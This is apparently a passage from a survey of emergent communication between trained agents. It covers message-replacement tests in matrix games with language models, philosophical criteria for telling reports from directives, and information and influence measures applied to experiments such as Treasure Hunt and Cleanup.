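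With messages, players changed their action between rounds 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent without. The average payoff per round rose by between 0.40 points (in the Prisoner's Dilemma) and 1.04 points (in Harmony), on a scale from 0 to 5. This gain alone does not prove that players used their partners' messages, because a player with a channel also writes its own message before acting, and any extra text in the prompt might make its choices more consistent.

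To examine these possibilities, Lorè and colleagues took recorded games, changed only the latest message and read off the model's probability of each action. Their outcome was expected switching, the chance that actions drawn from two consecutive rounds would differ:

E = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q,

where p and q are the probabilities of action A in the two rounds. The next table shows how far each message reduced expected switching compared with no message, in percentage points:

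| Latest message | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.94 | 4.40 | −0.43 | −0.75 |
| The model's own message, labeled as the partner's | 13.13 | 5.37 | −0.17 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated sentences, not labeled as the partner's | 7.39 | 4.82 | −0.63 | 2.42 |
| Unrelated sentences, labeled as the partner's | −8.19 | −0.52 | −6.38 | −10.92 |

The unrelated sentences stated simple facts, such as the color of the sky. The partner's message reduced Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, 5.6 points compared with the unlabeled sentences, and 21.1 points compared with the same sentences under the partner's name. For Granite, the partner's message seems to have no effect in the first comparison but has a 10.2-point effect in the third. The third comparison probably exaggerates the effect of real messages, because a partner's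 message about the sky is itself strange input in the middle of a game. Qwen's own messages had as much effect as its partner's when they carried the partner's name, perhaps because the two players tended to write similar things.

In a second experiment, Lorè and colleagues used two standard messages. In one, the partner said it would pursue the mutually beneficial outcome, and in the other, that it would put its own score first. They combined each message with a record in which the partner had just played A or B. After A, the selfish message raised Gemma's expected switching by 11.90 points relative to the cooperative one. After B, the selfish message lowered expected switching by 24.32 points. Averaging over both histories would show a drop of only 6.2 points, because the two effects partly cancel.

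Half the difference between the two contrasts measures how much the announcement's effect depends on the partner's last action. It was 18.11 points for Gemma, 20.29 for Falcon, 16.31 for Granite and 3.42 for Qwen. Gemma and Granite had behaved almost the same with real messages as with no messages, but they clearly responded differently to the standard announcements depending on the partner's last action.

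Qwen's low figure does not show that it listened less. Expected switching is zero for a player that always makes the same choice, whether A or B. A model that always played A after the cooperative announcement and always played B after the selfish one would therefore show no effect, even though its choice depended entirely on the message.

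## What makes a message a report or a directive

Replacing a message can show whether its content matters to the listener, but in the two-state game "the state is 0" and "perform act 0" would pass that test equally well. We need a criterion for what makes a message a report or a directive before we can ask whether any measure separates the two. Philosophers have considered who works out the act, what the message carries information about, and whether the listener needs information of its own. Some deny that a simple signal has to be either a report or a directive.

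### One signal, two readings

*Use theories of meaning between conventions and social norms* (Staudacher, 2010) gives the example of a green card that one friend shows another when it is rainy. The card seems to mean both that it is rainy and that the other friend is to take a raincoat.

Franke's *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning* describes Lewis's general method for assigning meanings to messages. A message's indicative meaning is the set of states in which the speaker sends it, and its imperative meaning is the set of acts it triggers. Every message has both meanings under this method, so it cannot sort messages into reports and directives.

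*Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2009) showed that the two meanings differ when agents are unsure how well others command the language. Suppose half the speakers in the two-state game know only message A and send it in both states. The indicative meaning of A is then "state 0 or state 1", which excludes nothing. But state 0 still has a probability of 2/3 when A arrives, so the listener does best to perform act 0, which is the only act in A's imperative meaning. It would be odd to conclude that A has become an order because some speakers don't know the other message.

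*Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (Huttegger, 2007) explains the philosopher Harms's idea of primitive content, which is that a simple signal both tracks the speaker's surroundings and prompts the listener to act. Its link to the surroundings determines when sending it is correct, and its link to action determines the proper response. Most English sentences do only one of these things, so no sentence exactly translates a monkey's warning cry.

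This seems the right description of the two-state game, and Huttegger agrees that such games lack the structure to support a finer distinction. But human languages distinguish reports from directives. Scientists state their findings in indicatives, while people often express norms as imperatives, and primitive content does not explain how the two differ. Each of the following criteria adds something to the game that could separate reports from directives.

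### Who works out the act

Lewis proposed in 1969 to distinguish reports from directives by who has to deliberate. A signal is a report if the listener must deliberate and the speaker need not, and a directive if the speaker must deliberate and the listener must not. Lewis calls a signal neutral if both descriptions fit.

A doctor usually works out what the patient should do and tells them, because the patient would understand little of the diagnosis. Someone who only needs a fact to make a decision would rather hear the fact. Huttegger finds a similar contrast among vervet monkeys. When they hear the alarm call for snakes, they stand on their hind legs and look around, and they still have to decide what to do. When they hear the call for leopards, they usually run up a tree at once.

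California ground squirrels have one alarm call for ground predators and another for birds of prey, but they sometimes give the ground call for a bird that is still far away and the bird call for a ground predator that is already close. Huttegger suggests that the ground call is a report, since a slow approach leaves time to choose a response, and that the bird call is a directive. But both calls could also be reports, "something is coming slowly" and "something is coming fast", and the squirrels' behavior would be the same.

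To build Lewis's test into a game, Huttegger made deliberation a move that players can choose. Both players earn 1 in these two cases and 0 in all others:

| State | Speaker | Listener |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates | Performs act 1 without deliberating |
| 2 | Does not deliberate | Deliberates and performs act 2 |

Each player has sixteen strategies, and only two of the 256 pairings succeed in both states. In one of them, the speaker sends A in state 1 and B in state 2. By Lewis's test, A is then a directive and B is a report.

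Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, reviews the objections to this account. One, from Zollman (2011), is that a report should give full information about the state but leave the act open, and a directive should do the reverse. But in the deliberation game, each message settles both, so A and B each carry 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the act.

Franke (2012) raises the other objection in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, arguing that models should use the criteria by which linguists distinguish types of clause across languages. Linguists who document a language do not identify its imperatives by checking whether the speaker or the hearer deliberated. Chen replies that this objection is weaker against an account that is also meant for animals, which have no clauses to compare. It is weaker for learned symbols for the same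 reason.

Franke also offers a model in which meanings evolve together with norms, because giving a directive changes what the hearer is supposed to do, as well as predicting or causing an act. The matrix games have no equivalent. An agent that disregarded a message in those games lost only whatever reward it missed through its choice of action, and no agent retained the message in the next round.

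Another difficulty with the deliberation game is that deliberating does not help the listener choose, because message B already settles that the listener performs act 2. "Deliberate" is only the name of a move that earns a reward in one state but not the other.

The test is also hard to apply to neural networks. Huttegger counts any mechanism that processes inputs and eventually produces an output as deliberation, and every network is such a mechanism. In the matrix games, an agent ran every input through the same layers, so it never did more computation for one message than for another. Applying Lewis's test would require agents that can choose to compute longer, or to look something up, before they act.

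### What the message carries information about

Zollman's criterion drops deliberation. As Chen states it, a message is a report if it carries perfect information about the state and less than perfect information about the act, and a directive if the reverse is true. When one speaker and one listener each follow a fixed rule and always succeed in the two-state game, a message carries perfect information about both the state and the act. Zollman therefore added a second listener, who has to act differently from the first.

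Suppose an overseer can see which of two robots is nearer to some apples. The nearer robot should gather the apples and the other should clear the path. Neither robot can see which of them is nearer, and each is equally likely to be. The overseer may send the two robots different messages. All three agents receive a reward of 1 if each robot does the right job and 0 otherwise.

(The payoff formula that Chen prints rewards the same pair of acts in both states. The robots could then earn the full reward with fixed jobs and no messages, and the arrangements described below would fail half the time. The acts in those arrangements imply that the rewarded pair is reversed in the second state, as in this example.)

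In the reporting arrangement, the overseer sends both robots A if robot 1 is nearer and B if robot 2 is nearer. Robot 1 gathers after A and clears after B, and robot 2 does the opposite. In the directing arrangement, the overseer sends A to whichever robot should gather and B to whichever should clear, and both robots treat the symbols alike. The following four cases each have a probability of 1/4:

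| Nearer robot | Listener | Reporting arrangement | Directing arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | Robot 1 | A, gathers | A, gathers |
| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | A, clears | B, clears |
| Robot 2 | Robot 1 | B, clears | B, clears |
| Robot 2 | Robot 2 | B, gathers | A, gathers |

A researcher who records only robot 1 gets the same data from both arrangements. Robot 1 receives A and gathers when it is nearer, and receives B and clears when it is not. Each of these two pairings of message and state occurs half the time, but would occur a quarter of the time if message and state were independent. Each therefore contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 bits, so the message carries 1 bit about the state. The same calculation gives 1 bit about the act. Robot 2's symbols differ between the arrangements, but mutual information does not depend on which symbol goes with which state or act, so it is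 also 1 bit for state and 1 bit for act with robot 2.

If we pool the two robots in the reporting arrangement, A still goes with "robot 1 is nearer" in half of all cases and B with "robot 2 is nearer" in the other half, so the message carries 1 bit about the state. But A goes with gathering once and with clearing once, and so does B, so each combination of message and act has a probability of 0.25, as independence predicts. Every logarithm is log₂(0.25/0.25) = 0, and the message carries no information about the act.

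In the directing arrangement, the pooled results are reversed. A reaches a robot once when robot 1 is nearer and once when robot 2 is nearer, and so does B, so the message carries 0 bits about the state. A robot always gathers when it receives A and clears when it receives B, so the message carries 1 bit about the act.

| Data used | Reporting: state / act | Directing: state / act |
|---|---|---|
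| Robot 1 only | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Robot 2 only | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Both robots pooled | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Both messages and both acts taken as pairs | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

The last row treats the two messages sent in a round as a single message and the two acts as a single act. The overseer sends the same letter to both robots in the reporting arrangement, either A or B, and sends A to one robot and B to the other in the directing arrangement. Either kind of pair is enough to tell which robot is nearer and what each robot will do, so the difference between the arrangements disappears again.

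All the evidence for a difference therefore comes from ignoring which robot received the message. Pooling the data also made IC miss a listener in the matrix games, where opposite responses cancelled. That was an error because the question there was whether the agent listened. Here both robots depend entirely on their messages, and the zero shows only that they do not share one response to each symbol.

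That may not be enough to make A an order in the directing arrangement. A could also mean "you are the nearer one", a report whose truth depends on who receives it, like "you are tall". Pooled over listeners, this report would score 0 bits about the state and 1 bit about the act, just like "gather". In the reporting arrangement, A could instead be a standing order to the team, "robot 1 gathers and robot 2 clears".

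Pooling also requires both listeners to share a set of acts. If one robot could only gather or clear and the other could only fly or take photographs, they would have no acts in common to compare with the messages.

Chen also objects that the overseer and robots in Zollman's game can't learn a perfect signaling system with both reports and directives, whereas a speaker of English can use both in the same conversation. The game has four perfect signaling systems, two with only reports and two with only directives.

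### Imperfect agents and the choice of states

Trained agents make mistakes, and mistakes alone can change whether a message counts as a report or a directive under Zollman's criterion. If the speaker in the two-state game sends the wrong message one time in five and the listener follows every message, the message carries 0.28 bits about the state and 1 bit about the act. It is a directive because it carries perfect information only about the act. If instead the listener errs one time in five and the speaker never does, the figures are reversed and the message is a report. One could treat small differences as neutral, but the criterion gives no threshold, and the difference here is not small.

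The label also depends on how finely the researcher divides up the states. To see this, it helps to have a score for a single message. Franke gives one that comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms:

I(m) = D_KL[ P(t|m) ‖ P(t) ],

where t is the state and D_KL is the divergence that Jaques and colleagues used to measure influence. Replacing states with acts gives the information about acts.

*Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, by Martínez and Klein (2016), used a signaling game to model communication within an organism, and argued that pain mostly has imperative content. The word "predominantly" allows for a mixture of imperative and other content, whereas Zollman's criterion distinguishes only between perfect and imperfect information.

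Suppose the skin has eight equally likely states, and in four of them an insect, wool, a nettle or dryness irritates it. An itch occurs in exactly these four states and always leads to scratching. It raises the probability of each irritating state from 1/8 to 1/4, so it carries 1 bit about the state, while identifying the cause would take 3. It also raises the probability of scratching from 1/2 to 1, which is 1 bit and is complete information about the act. By Zollman's criterion, the itch is a directive.

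If the researcher lists only two states, "scratching would help" and "scratching would not help", the itch also carries perfect information about the state and is no longer a directive, even though the organism has not changed. The itch carries 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the act with either list, so raw scores in bits would not reveal the asymmetry. The researcher has to compare each score with its maximum, which comes from the researcher's own list.

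The same goes for acts. In an example Chen gives for the deliberation game, an animal learns that a predator is near and has time to find a tree that is tall and sturdy enough. The message settles what the animal should do if "climb a tree" counts as one act, but if climbing each tree counts as a separate act, the message leaves the choice open and looks more like a report.

### Whether the listener needs information of its own

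Chen starts from the fact that many languages mark the difference between reports and directives. "The door is closed" and "Close the door" concern the same state of affairs but have different forms in English. The simplest game with such a marker needs two-part messages and a listener that sometimes has to consult information the speaker lacks.

We can give this abstract game a story. A scout sees whether something is happening to the east or the west, and whether it is an emergency or a find of apples. The scout sends two symbols to a listener, who then goes east or west. Only the listener knows whether its basket is empty or full. In an emergency, the listener should go toward it. If there are apples, the listener should go toward them with an empty basket and the opposite way with a full one. All eight combinations of side, event and basket are equally likely.

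In one successful code, the first symbol stands for "emergency" or "find" and the second for "east" or "west". After "emergency, east", the listener can set off at once. After "find, east", it has to check its basket first. Chen therefore interprets the first symbol as a marker of mood, while "east" contributes the same content to both messages. A message is a directive if the marker and the rest of the message together determine the act, and a report if they don't.

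Twenty-four codes give each of the scout's four observations its own message, and all of them allow perfect play. In eight, each symbol stands for one feature of the situation. In the other sixteen, one of the two symbols has no fixed meaning. For example, it might stand for east in an emergency and for west otherwise. Chen simulated players who learn by drawing balls from urns. When they reached one of the 24 codes, it was one of the eight in which each symbol stands for one feature about a third of the time, as expected if no code had an advantage.

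Scoring the messages of the regular code shows how this criterion relates to Zollman's:

| Message | About what the scout saw | About the whole situation, including the basket | About the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Emergency", with either side | 2 of 2 bits | 2 of 3 bits | 1 of 1 bit |
| "Find", with either side | 2 of 2 bits | 2 of 3 bits | 0 of 1 bit |

If the state is only what the scout saw, Zollman's criterion makes the "find" messages reports but leaves the "emergency" messages unclassified, because they carry perfect information about both state and act. If the state includes the basket, the "emergency" messages are directives and the "find" messages are unclassified. No single choice of states reproduces both of Chen's labels.

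The listener responds to news of a find, despite the zero in the table. With the basket held fixed, changing "east" to "west" reverses the listener's direction every time, as it does in an emergency. The two cases differ only in the pooled score, which is zero for finds because full and empty baskets lead to opposite acts.

Chen acknowledges the objection that the game may contain only reports, since the first symbol tracks whether there is an emergency and may simply report that. Chen replies that it is also plausible to read the game as containing both reports and directives, and that this reading would be more plausible if the listener had to decide whether to consult its own information before acting. That change would bring back part of Lewis's test, because the listener's deliberation would affect its choice.

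The criterion also makes the label depend on the listener's circumstances. If someone empties the listener's basket after every trip, so that it is never full, "find, east" becomes enough to determine the act. The message is then a directive, even though the scout behaves as before. In the two-state game the listener sees only the message, so every useful message there would also be a directive if sufficiency were all that mattered.

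An ordinary order is plainly a directive, but it may not by itself determine exactly what the hearer will do. "Take the ladder if your hands are free" leaves the hearer to supply a fact that the speaker may not know. Even "Close the door" requires someone who can see which way the door swings.

### Announcements

In the matrix games, the messages that correlated with an agent's behavior concerned its own next action. A message such as "I will play 1" resembles a report because it can turn out true or false, but it describes neither a state the speaker has observed nor an act the listener should perform. Unlike someone who wrongly reports rain, the speaker can still make the message true, by playing 1.

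By Lewis's test, an announcement may be neither a report nor a directive, because the speaker has to deliberate about its own action and the listener has to work out the best response to it. In Chen's terms, the classification depends on the game, even though the speaker only states its plans in both games below. If the two agents simply need to choose the same action, "I will play 1" would be a directive, because it gives the listener all the information it needs. With random payoffs, the same words would be a report, because the listener also has to consult the payoff tables.

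Zollman's criterion seems to misclassify messages that announce what the speaker is about to do. Suppose two robots need to meet at one of two gates. The speaker picks a gate at random, announces it and goes there, and the listener follows. The message carries 0 bits about anything the speaker observed and 1 bit about what the listener does, so the criterion classes it as a perfect directive. If the speaker's own next action counts as part of the state, the message also carries 1 bit about the state, and the criterion classes it as neither a report nor a directive.

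## Why high scores on both measures leave the question open

Suppose the treasure in the two-state game is either on the right or on the left. The speaker sends A for right and B for left, and the listener goes right after A and left after B. The message carries 1 bit about the treasure and 1 bit about the listener's move, and CIC with equal message weights is also 1 bit. These figures would be the same whether A meant "the treasure is on the right" or "go right".

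### The argument

1. The measures of signaling and listening are all calculations from how often observations, messages and actions occur together, how the listener responds to each message it might receive, and how much reward the agents earn.
2. In some settings, a pair that uses A to mean "the treasure is on the right" and a pair that uses A to mean "go right" agree on all of these.
3. A calculation gives the same result whenever its inputs are the same.
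4. In such a setting, therefore, every measure gives both pairs the same score.
5. Adding the scores up, comparing them or training a classifier on them is just another calculation from the same inputs, so no combination of scores can tell the pairs apart either.

Premise 2 needs the most support, and two pairs of hand-written programs provide it. In the reporting pair, the speaker's program looks up which side the treasure is on and sends the letter for that side. The listener's program stores the side, looks up on a map which path leads there, and takes it. In the directing pair, the speaker's program looks up the path on the map and sends the letter for that path, and the listener's program takes that path.

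As long as the right-hand path leads to the right-hand treasure, the two pairs behave identically in every round, including when a researcher replaces A with B. Lowe and colleagues advise researchers to intervene on the environment as well as on the message, but moving the treasure by hand changes the letter in both pairs. Reading the programs would reveal the difference, but the scores depend only on the programs' behavior.

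Reward doesn't separate reports from directives either. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) studies signaling games in which a designer decides how much the receiver learns about the sender's choice. It proves that any equilibrium (a set of rules that no player gains by abandoning alone) has a counterpart in which each signal recommends an act and the receiver always follows the recommendation and earns the same payoff.

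Recommendations may carry less information about the state than the signals they replace. Suppose the treasure is equally likely to be in any of four tunnels, two in the left half of the map and two in the right, and the listener only has to choose a half. Four messages, one for each tunnel, carry 2 bits about the treasure's location, while two messages, one for each half, carry 1 bit. Both sets of messages carry 1 bit about the listener's choice and earn the same reward. Carrying less information about the location doesn't prove that the two messages are recommendations, because they could mean "the treasure is in the left half" and "the treasure is in the right half".

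The argument applies only where the report and directive readings predict the same results for everything the researcher measures. A richer setting may separate them, which was the purpose of the pooled scores in Zollman's game with two listeners.

### A tempting shortcut

There seems to be an easy way out, which is to let signaling measures detect reports and listening measures detect directives. *A model of interaction semantics* (2020) comes close to this in its account of Lewis. It calls a signal indicative if its relation to the sender's state predominates, imperative if its relation to the receiver's action predominates, and neutral if it has both. It also gives Skyrms's formulas for the strength of each relation,

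log( p(s|m) / p(s) ) and log( p(a|m) / p(a) ),

where s is a state, a is an action and m is the signal. One could then classify a signal by comparing the two results.

The usual descriptions of the measures encourage the same idea. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains positive signaling as "The speaker is saying something" and positive listening as "The listener is acting on it". These are fair summaries, but a reader could easily take the first to mean "report" and the second to mean "order".

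In the treasure example, A raises both the probability that the treasure is on the right and the probability that the listener goes right from 1/2 to 1. Both formulas give 1 bit, so neither relation is stronger.

This is what we should expect of any message that works well. If the listener has no other source of information about the state, then

I(state; act) ≤ I(state; message) and I(state; act) ≤ I(message; act).

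The listener's act cannot carry more information about the state than the message does, or more than the act carries about the message. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. With two equally likely states, if a listener chooses correctly 80 percent of the time, its acts carry at least 0.28 bits about the state. The message must therefore carry at least 0.28 bits about the state and at least 0.28 bits about the act. If the listener is always right, both figures are 1 bit. A useful message must therefore score above zero on both measures, whether it is a report or a directive.

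A report that has no effect on anyone may still be informative, but it isn't doing the job of a report. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) capture this in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* by distinguishing informational from functional content. The informational content of a message is the probability of each state given that message. A message has functional content only if some selection process, such as learning, keeps the agents' rules in place and the listener responds to the message differently than to at least one other message. The functional content is the state or states in which that response helps keep the rules in place.

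In the two-state game, if a speaker sends a different message in each state, its messages have full informational content even if the listener always performs the wrong act. They have no functional content, because learning would not preserve rules that earn no reward. A signaling measure still gives this speaker the highest possible score.

Conversely, directives usually have to depend on what the speaker observes to be useful. Suppose the speaker in the treasure example sends A or B at random to a listener that always obeys. CIC is 1 bit, but the listener finds the treasure only half the time, as it would by guessing. To give useful orders, the speaker has to look at where the treasure is, which makes its orders as informative about the treasure as reports would be. The guards who used a random symbol to choose the same gate are an exception, because either gate was fine as long as they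 both went there.

Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, explain why the two sides are so closely tied. In a system that learning has stabilized, the speaker sends each message because of how the listener responds to it, and the listener responds that way because of when the speaker sends it. They also describe two traditions in the theory of meaning, one that starts from what senders try to convey or get receivers to do, and another that starts from how receivers interpret a sign. They think both traditions tend to favor one side of the exchange. The shortcut has a similar fault because it tries to infer a message's role from only one side.

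### Treasure Hunt

Treasure Hunt is a good test case for the argument because Eccles and colleagues published figures for both the speaker and the listener and also replaced the messages. The map is 24 squares wide and 18 high, with one horizontal tunnel along the top and another along the bottom. Four vertical tunnels lead down from the top tunnel and stop just short of the bottom one. The treasure is at the lower end of one of the four.

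Each agent sees only a five-by-five area around itself. The finder moves along the bottom tunnel, where it can see the treasure but not reach it. The collector starts in the top tunnel and, without help, has to search the vertical tunnels one by one. When it reaches the treasure, both agents receive a reward of 1 and a new treasure appears at the end of a random tunnel. An episode lasts 500 steps, and the agents can send one of five symbols at each step.

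In 50 runs without communication, no pair finished training with a reward above 13. Pairs trained with additional terms that encouraged both signaling and listening averaged 15.4 in their good runs. The table covers the typical run, in which the finder kept signaling from the rightmost tunnel (tunnel 4). For each symbol the finder sent, it shows where the treasure was and how the collector moved, in percent over 100 episodes.

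| Symbol | Tunnel 1 | Tunnel 2 | Tunnel 3 | Tunnel 4 | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 35 | 46 | 14 | 46 | 34 | 5 |
| 1 | 36 | 35 | 22 | 7 | 20 | 5 | 49 | 26 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 75 | 48 | 32 | 17 | 3 |
| 3 | 32 | 35 | 24 | 9 | 78 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 27 | 28 | 24 | 20 | 14 | 3 | 73 | 9 |

When the finder sent symbol 2, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel 75 percent of the time. The collector's most common move was up, which makes sense because a collector in another tunnel has to climb out, go right, and then go down into the rightmost tunnel. So if symbol 2 is an order, it must be something like "go to the rightmost tunnel" rather than "go right".

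In this run, Eccles and colleagues replaced the finder's messages with a constant symbol, symbol 2, and the collector's average time to the rightmost tunnel fell from 100.6 steps to 36.1. They measured the time to a square just out of sight of the treasure, so the collector could not have found its way there by seeing the treasure.

Both readings of symbol 2 predict all of these results:

| Result | "The treasure is in the rightmost tunnel" | "Go to the rightmost tunnel" |
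|---|---|---|
| The treasure is there 75 percent of the time | The finder's reports are usually true | The finder usually sends the collector to the right place |
| The collector mostly goes up or right | It is heading for the place where it expects treasure | It is carrying out the order from wherever it happens to be |
| A constant symbol 2 cuts the time from 100.6 to 36.1 steps | The collector relies on the report whether or not it is true | The collector obeys the order whether or not it makes sense |
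| Communication raises the reward | The collector knows where to look | The collector goes where the finder sends it |

Eccles and colleagues write that the finder "reports" whether there is treasure in the tunnel. They could equally have written that it calls the collector over when there is treasure to fetch.

Functional content, as Shea and colleagues define it, doesn't settle whether symbol 2 is a report or a directive either. The symbol's informational content is the set of four probabilities in the table. If learning has stabilized, its functional content is roughly "the treasure is in the rightmost tunnel", because going there is rewarded only when the treasure is there. This explains how the symbol can keep the same meaning even though the finder is wrong a quarter of the time. But Shea and colleagues define functional content in terms of states, and a parallel definition in terms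 of acts would give "go to the rightmost tunnel".

Other rows of the table look more promising as evidence of directives. Symbols 1 and 3 occur with nearly the same treasure locations, yet the collector went up 78 percent of the time with symbol 3 and only 20 percent of the time with symbol 1. Symbol 4 is almost unrelated to the treasure's location, but the collector went down 73 percent of the time with it. Perhaps symbol 3 means "climb out" and symbol 4 means "go down".

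But timing could produce the same pattern. A collector that has just taken the treasure from the rightmost tunnel usually has to climb out, whatever message it receives. If the finder sends symbol 3 when the treasure has just disappeared from view and symbol 1 later, symbol 3 will coincide with climbing even if the collector ignores it. Symbol 3 could then be a report that the treasure has just gone. The constant message was always symbol 2 in this run, so the experiment doesn't show how the collector would respond to other symbols.

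The run with the highest reward has a similar pair of symbols. The treasure was in the rightmost tunnel 48 percent of the time with symbol 0 and 44 percent with symbol 2, but the collector went up 49 percent of the time with symbol 0 and 25 percent with symbol 2. Again, the difference in the collector's movement could come from an instruction or from the stage of the trip at which the finder sends each symbol.

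In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the blind predator turned toward the prey after its partner's broadcast. That broadcast is just as ambiguous, since it could mean "prey here" or "come here." The paper measures signaling with another version of speaker consistency, which is how similar the messages about the same type of event are to one another. Predators that always broadcast the same message when they find prey would score high with either meaning.

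### Is there a fact to find?

One could conclude that the question has no answer. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* describes the meanings that evolve in Lewis's games as "functionally ambiguous", a hybrid of assertion and directive. Planer and Godfrey-Smith think people are too eager to detect signs, because our experience with words and maps leads us to describe marginal cases in terms that fit only the clear ones. The word "reports" in the account of Treasure Hunt may be an example.

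Choosing the simpler translation doesn't help much in telling reports from directives. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* gives the example of Brutus, the alpha male of a chimpanzee group in Taï National Park. When Brutus drummed on one tree and then another, the group changed course to follow the direction between them. When he drummed twice on the same tree, the group rested for about an hour. When he drummed twice on one tree and then once on another, the group rested briefly and then changed course. Huttegger finds it hard not to interpret these signals as imperatives and thinks a purely indicative translation would be rather complicated. But "I'm going to rest and then go that way" isn't very complicated, and it would work if the group follows Brutus anyway. In Treasure Hunt, the two translations of symbol 2 are about equally simple.

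A better reply is that the readings differ in what would happen if conditions changed. Suppose someone swaps the paths in the treasure example, so that the left-hand path now leads to the right-hand treasure. If only the listener has the new map, the reporting pair still finds the treasure and the directing pair goes the wrong way. If only the speaker has it, the results are reversed. The two pairs already differed before the swap, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

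This reply won't settle the question for every pair of agents. The listener in the urn model has one urn for each message and doesn't represent where the treasure is separately from which path to take. If the paths change, it can only unlearn its old response and learn another. The objection seems right for such learners. A neural network that has a memory and can see its own surroundings might represent the two separately, but training may never have required it to. Its behavior in new conditions could then fit neither reading.

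### Coordination with mismatched codes

In an experiment by Kondylidis and colleagues, trained agents differed in a way that stays hidden until conditions change. The experiment was run 1,000 times with two agents. In about 40 percent of the runs, the trained listener responded to the speaker's signal as the speaker itself would have, in at least nine out of ten episodes. In another 40 percent, it did so in at most one out of ten, although these pairs earned just as much reward.

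The standard scores would not reveal the mismatch between agents P and Q. P sends signal x for state 0, and Q sends it for state 1. Whichever agent is speaking, the signal carries 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the listener's act, as it would if they shared a code. Lowe and colleagues calculate their scores for each speaker separately. Pooling the data from both speakers would reveal the mismatch, because x would then occur equally often with each state and each act, and both scores would fall to 0 bits.

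The mismatch also appeared when a third agent joined the pairs. The average reward recovered to only 80 percent of the maximum, even after another 10,000 episodes. Groups that began with three freely mixing agents reached 99 percent after a fourth joined.

This experiment shows that agents with the same rewards, and the same scores in each direction, can differ in how they would behave with a new partner. It doesn't show that trained agents differ in whether their messages are reports or directives, because that is a separate question from whether two agents share a code.

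The mismatch could also mislead the agents about their task. Suppose P assumes that Q interprets signals as P does, and tries to work out which acts earn rewards. P sends x in state 0 and gets the reward. Since P would answer x with act 1, it concludes that act 1 is correct in state 0. But Q performed act 0, so P would get the entire payoff table backwards.

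## Does influence on the listener show that a message is informative?

Even if scores cannot separate reports from directives, influence might at least show that a message carries information the listener can use. Jaques and colleagues argued that it does, as long as the listener is free to ignore the message. The main evidence for their view comes from experiments in which they rewarded agents for influencing one another.

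### The influence reward

The agents play two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in groups of five. Each agent can gain in the short run by being selfish, but they all earn more if they cooperate. An agent gets a reward of 1 for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent cannot collect apples while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and they stop growing back if the agents pick them too quickly. In both games an agent can also fire a beam, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the reward of any agent it hits by 50.

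An agent rewarded for influence receives

r = αe + βc,

where e is what it earns in the game, c is its influence on the other agents (the divergence defined earlier, summed over listeners), and α and β are weights.

The first experiment had no message channel, so agents had to influence one another through their actions. One agent in Cleanup learned to stand still unless it was going after an apple, so another agent that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view. But an action can also influence another agent without informing it. In a separate test, one agent started inside a closed box, and another could either open the box or just collect apples. Ordinary agents never opened the box, while agents rewarded for influence opened it in 88 percent of episodes. The trapped agent then behaved differently mainly because it could get out. Jaques and colleagues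 acknowledge that an agent may also be able to influence another uncooperatively.

They think messages avoid this problem. In their second experiment, each agent sent a symbol at every step and the others received it one step later. The influence reward applied only to the choice of messages. Agents learned which actions to take from the game's rewards alone.

### From influence to information

The reasoning of Jaques and colleagues can be set out like this:

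1. A listener learns how to act only from its own reward in the game.
2. Nothing forces it to respond to a message.
3. It will therefore respond to a message only if responding helps it earn reward.
4. A message can help only by carrying information that is useful to the listener.
5. A message that influences a listener therefore carries useful information.

Their results seem to support this. The agents rewarded for influential messages finished with a collective reward of 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for ordinary agents without a channel. For most of training, they also did better than agents that had the channel but learned their messages from game rewards alone.

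In Cleanup, the best training settings had α = 0 for messages, so speakers learned what to send from influence alone. If those messages helped, the listeners' learning must have made them useful. In Harvest, the best settings had α = 1. The gains could also have come from the network each agent shared between choosing actions and choosing messages, since learning to send influential messages would also have changed the layers it used for acting. Scrambling the messages would show how much the gains depended on their content.

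Across 100 combinations of training settings and random starting points, Jaques and colleagues also found that agents that responded more to messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They took this as evidence that the more responsive agents had received useful information.

Good training settings could produce the same correlation. Suppose half of the settings are good and half are bad, and influence and reward are unrelated among agents with the same settings. If the good settings raise the average of each by two within-setting standard deviations, the correlation over all agents is 0.5. Jaques and colleagues normalized the figures before correlating them, but they do not say whether they did this within each run. If they did, that would remove the differences between settings. Even then, an agent that learned better than its partners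 might both respond more and earn more.

### Listeners that respond for nothing

Premise 3 is too strong, because a response that doesn't lower reward can survive learning. Suppose an apple is three squares up and three squares to the right of a robot, so the robot can start in either direction and arrive just as soon. If it goes up first after message A and right first after message B, a speaker that picks A or B at random has 1 bit of influence over its first move, even though the message carries no information about the apple.

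A listener may even keep responding to messages when it would do better to ignore them. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (Martinez, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CORAL, a system in which an information agent sends 32 numbers at each step to a control agent. The control agent moves through a small grid world and learns from its own reward. Martinez and colleagues measured influence by comparing the control agent's action probabilities when it received the message with those when it received zeros instead. They also trained a control agent on random messages. Influence stayed very high throughout its training, in several tasks higher than with the real messages, and the agent failed to solve the harder tasks consistently. Part of the influence score may reflect an unusual reaction to the zeros, but the agent apparently never learned to ignore the random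 messages, although it was free to do so.

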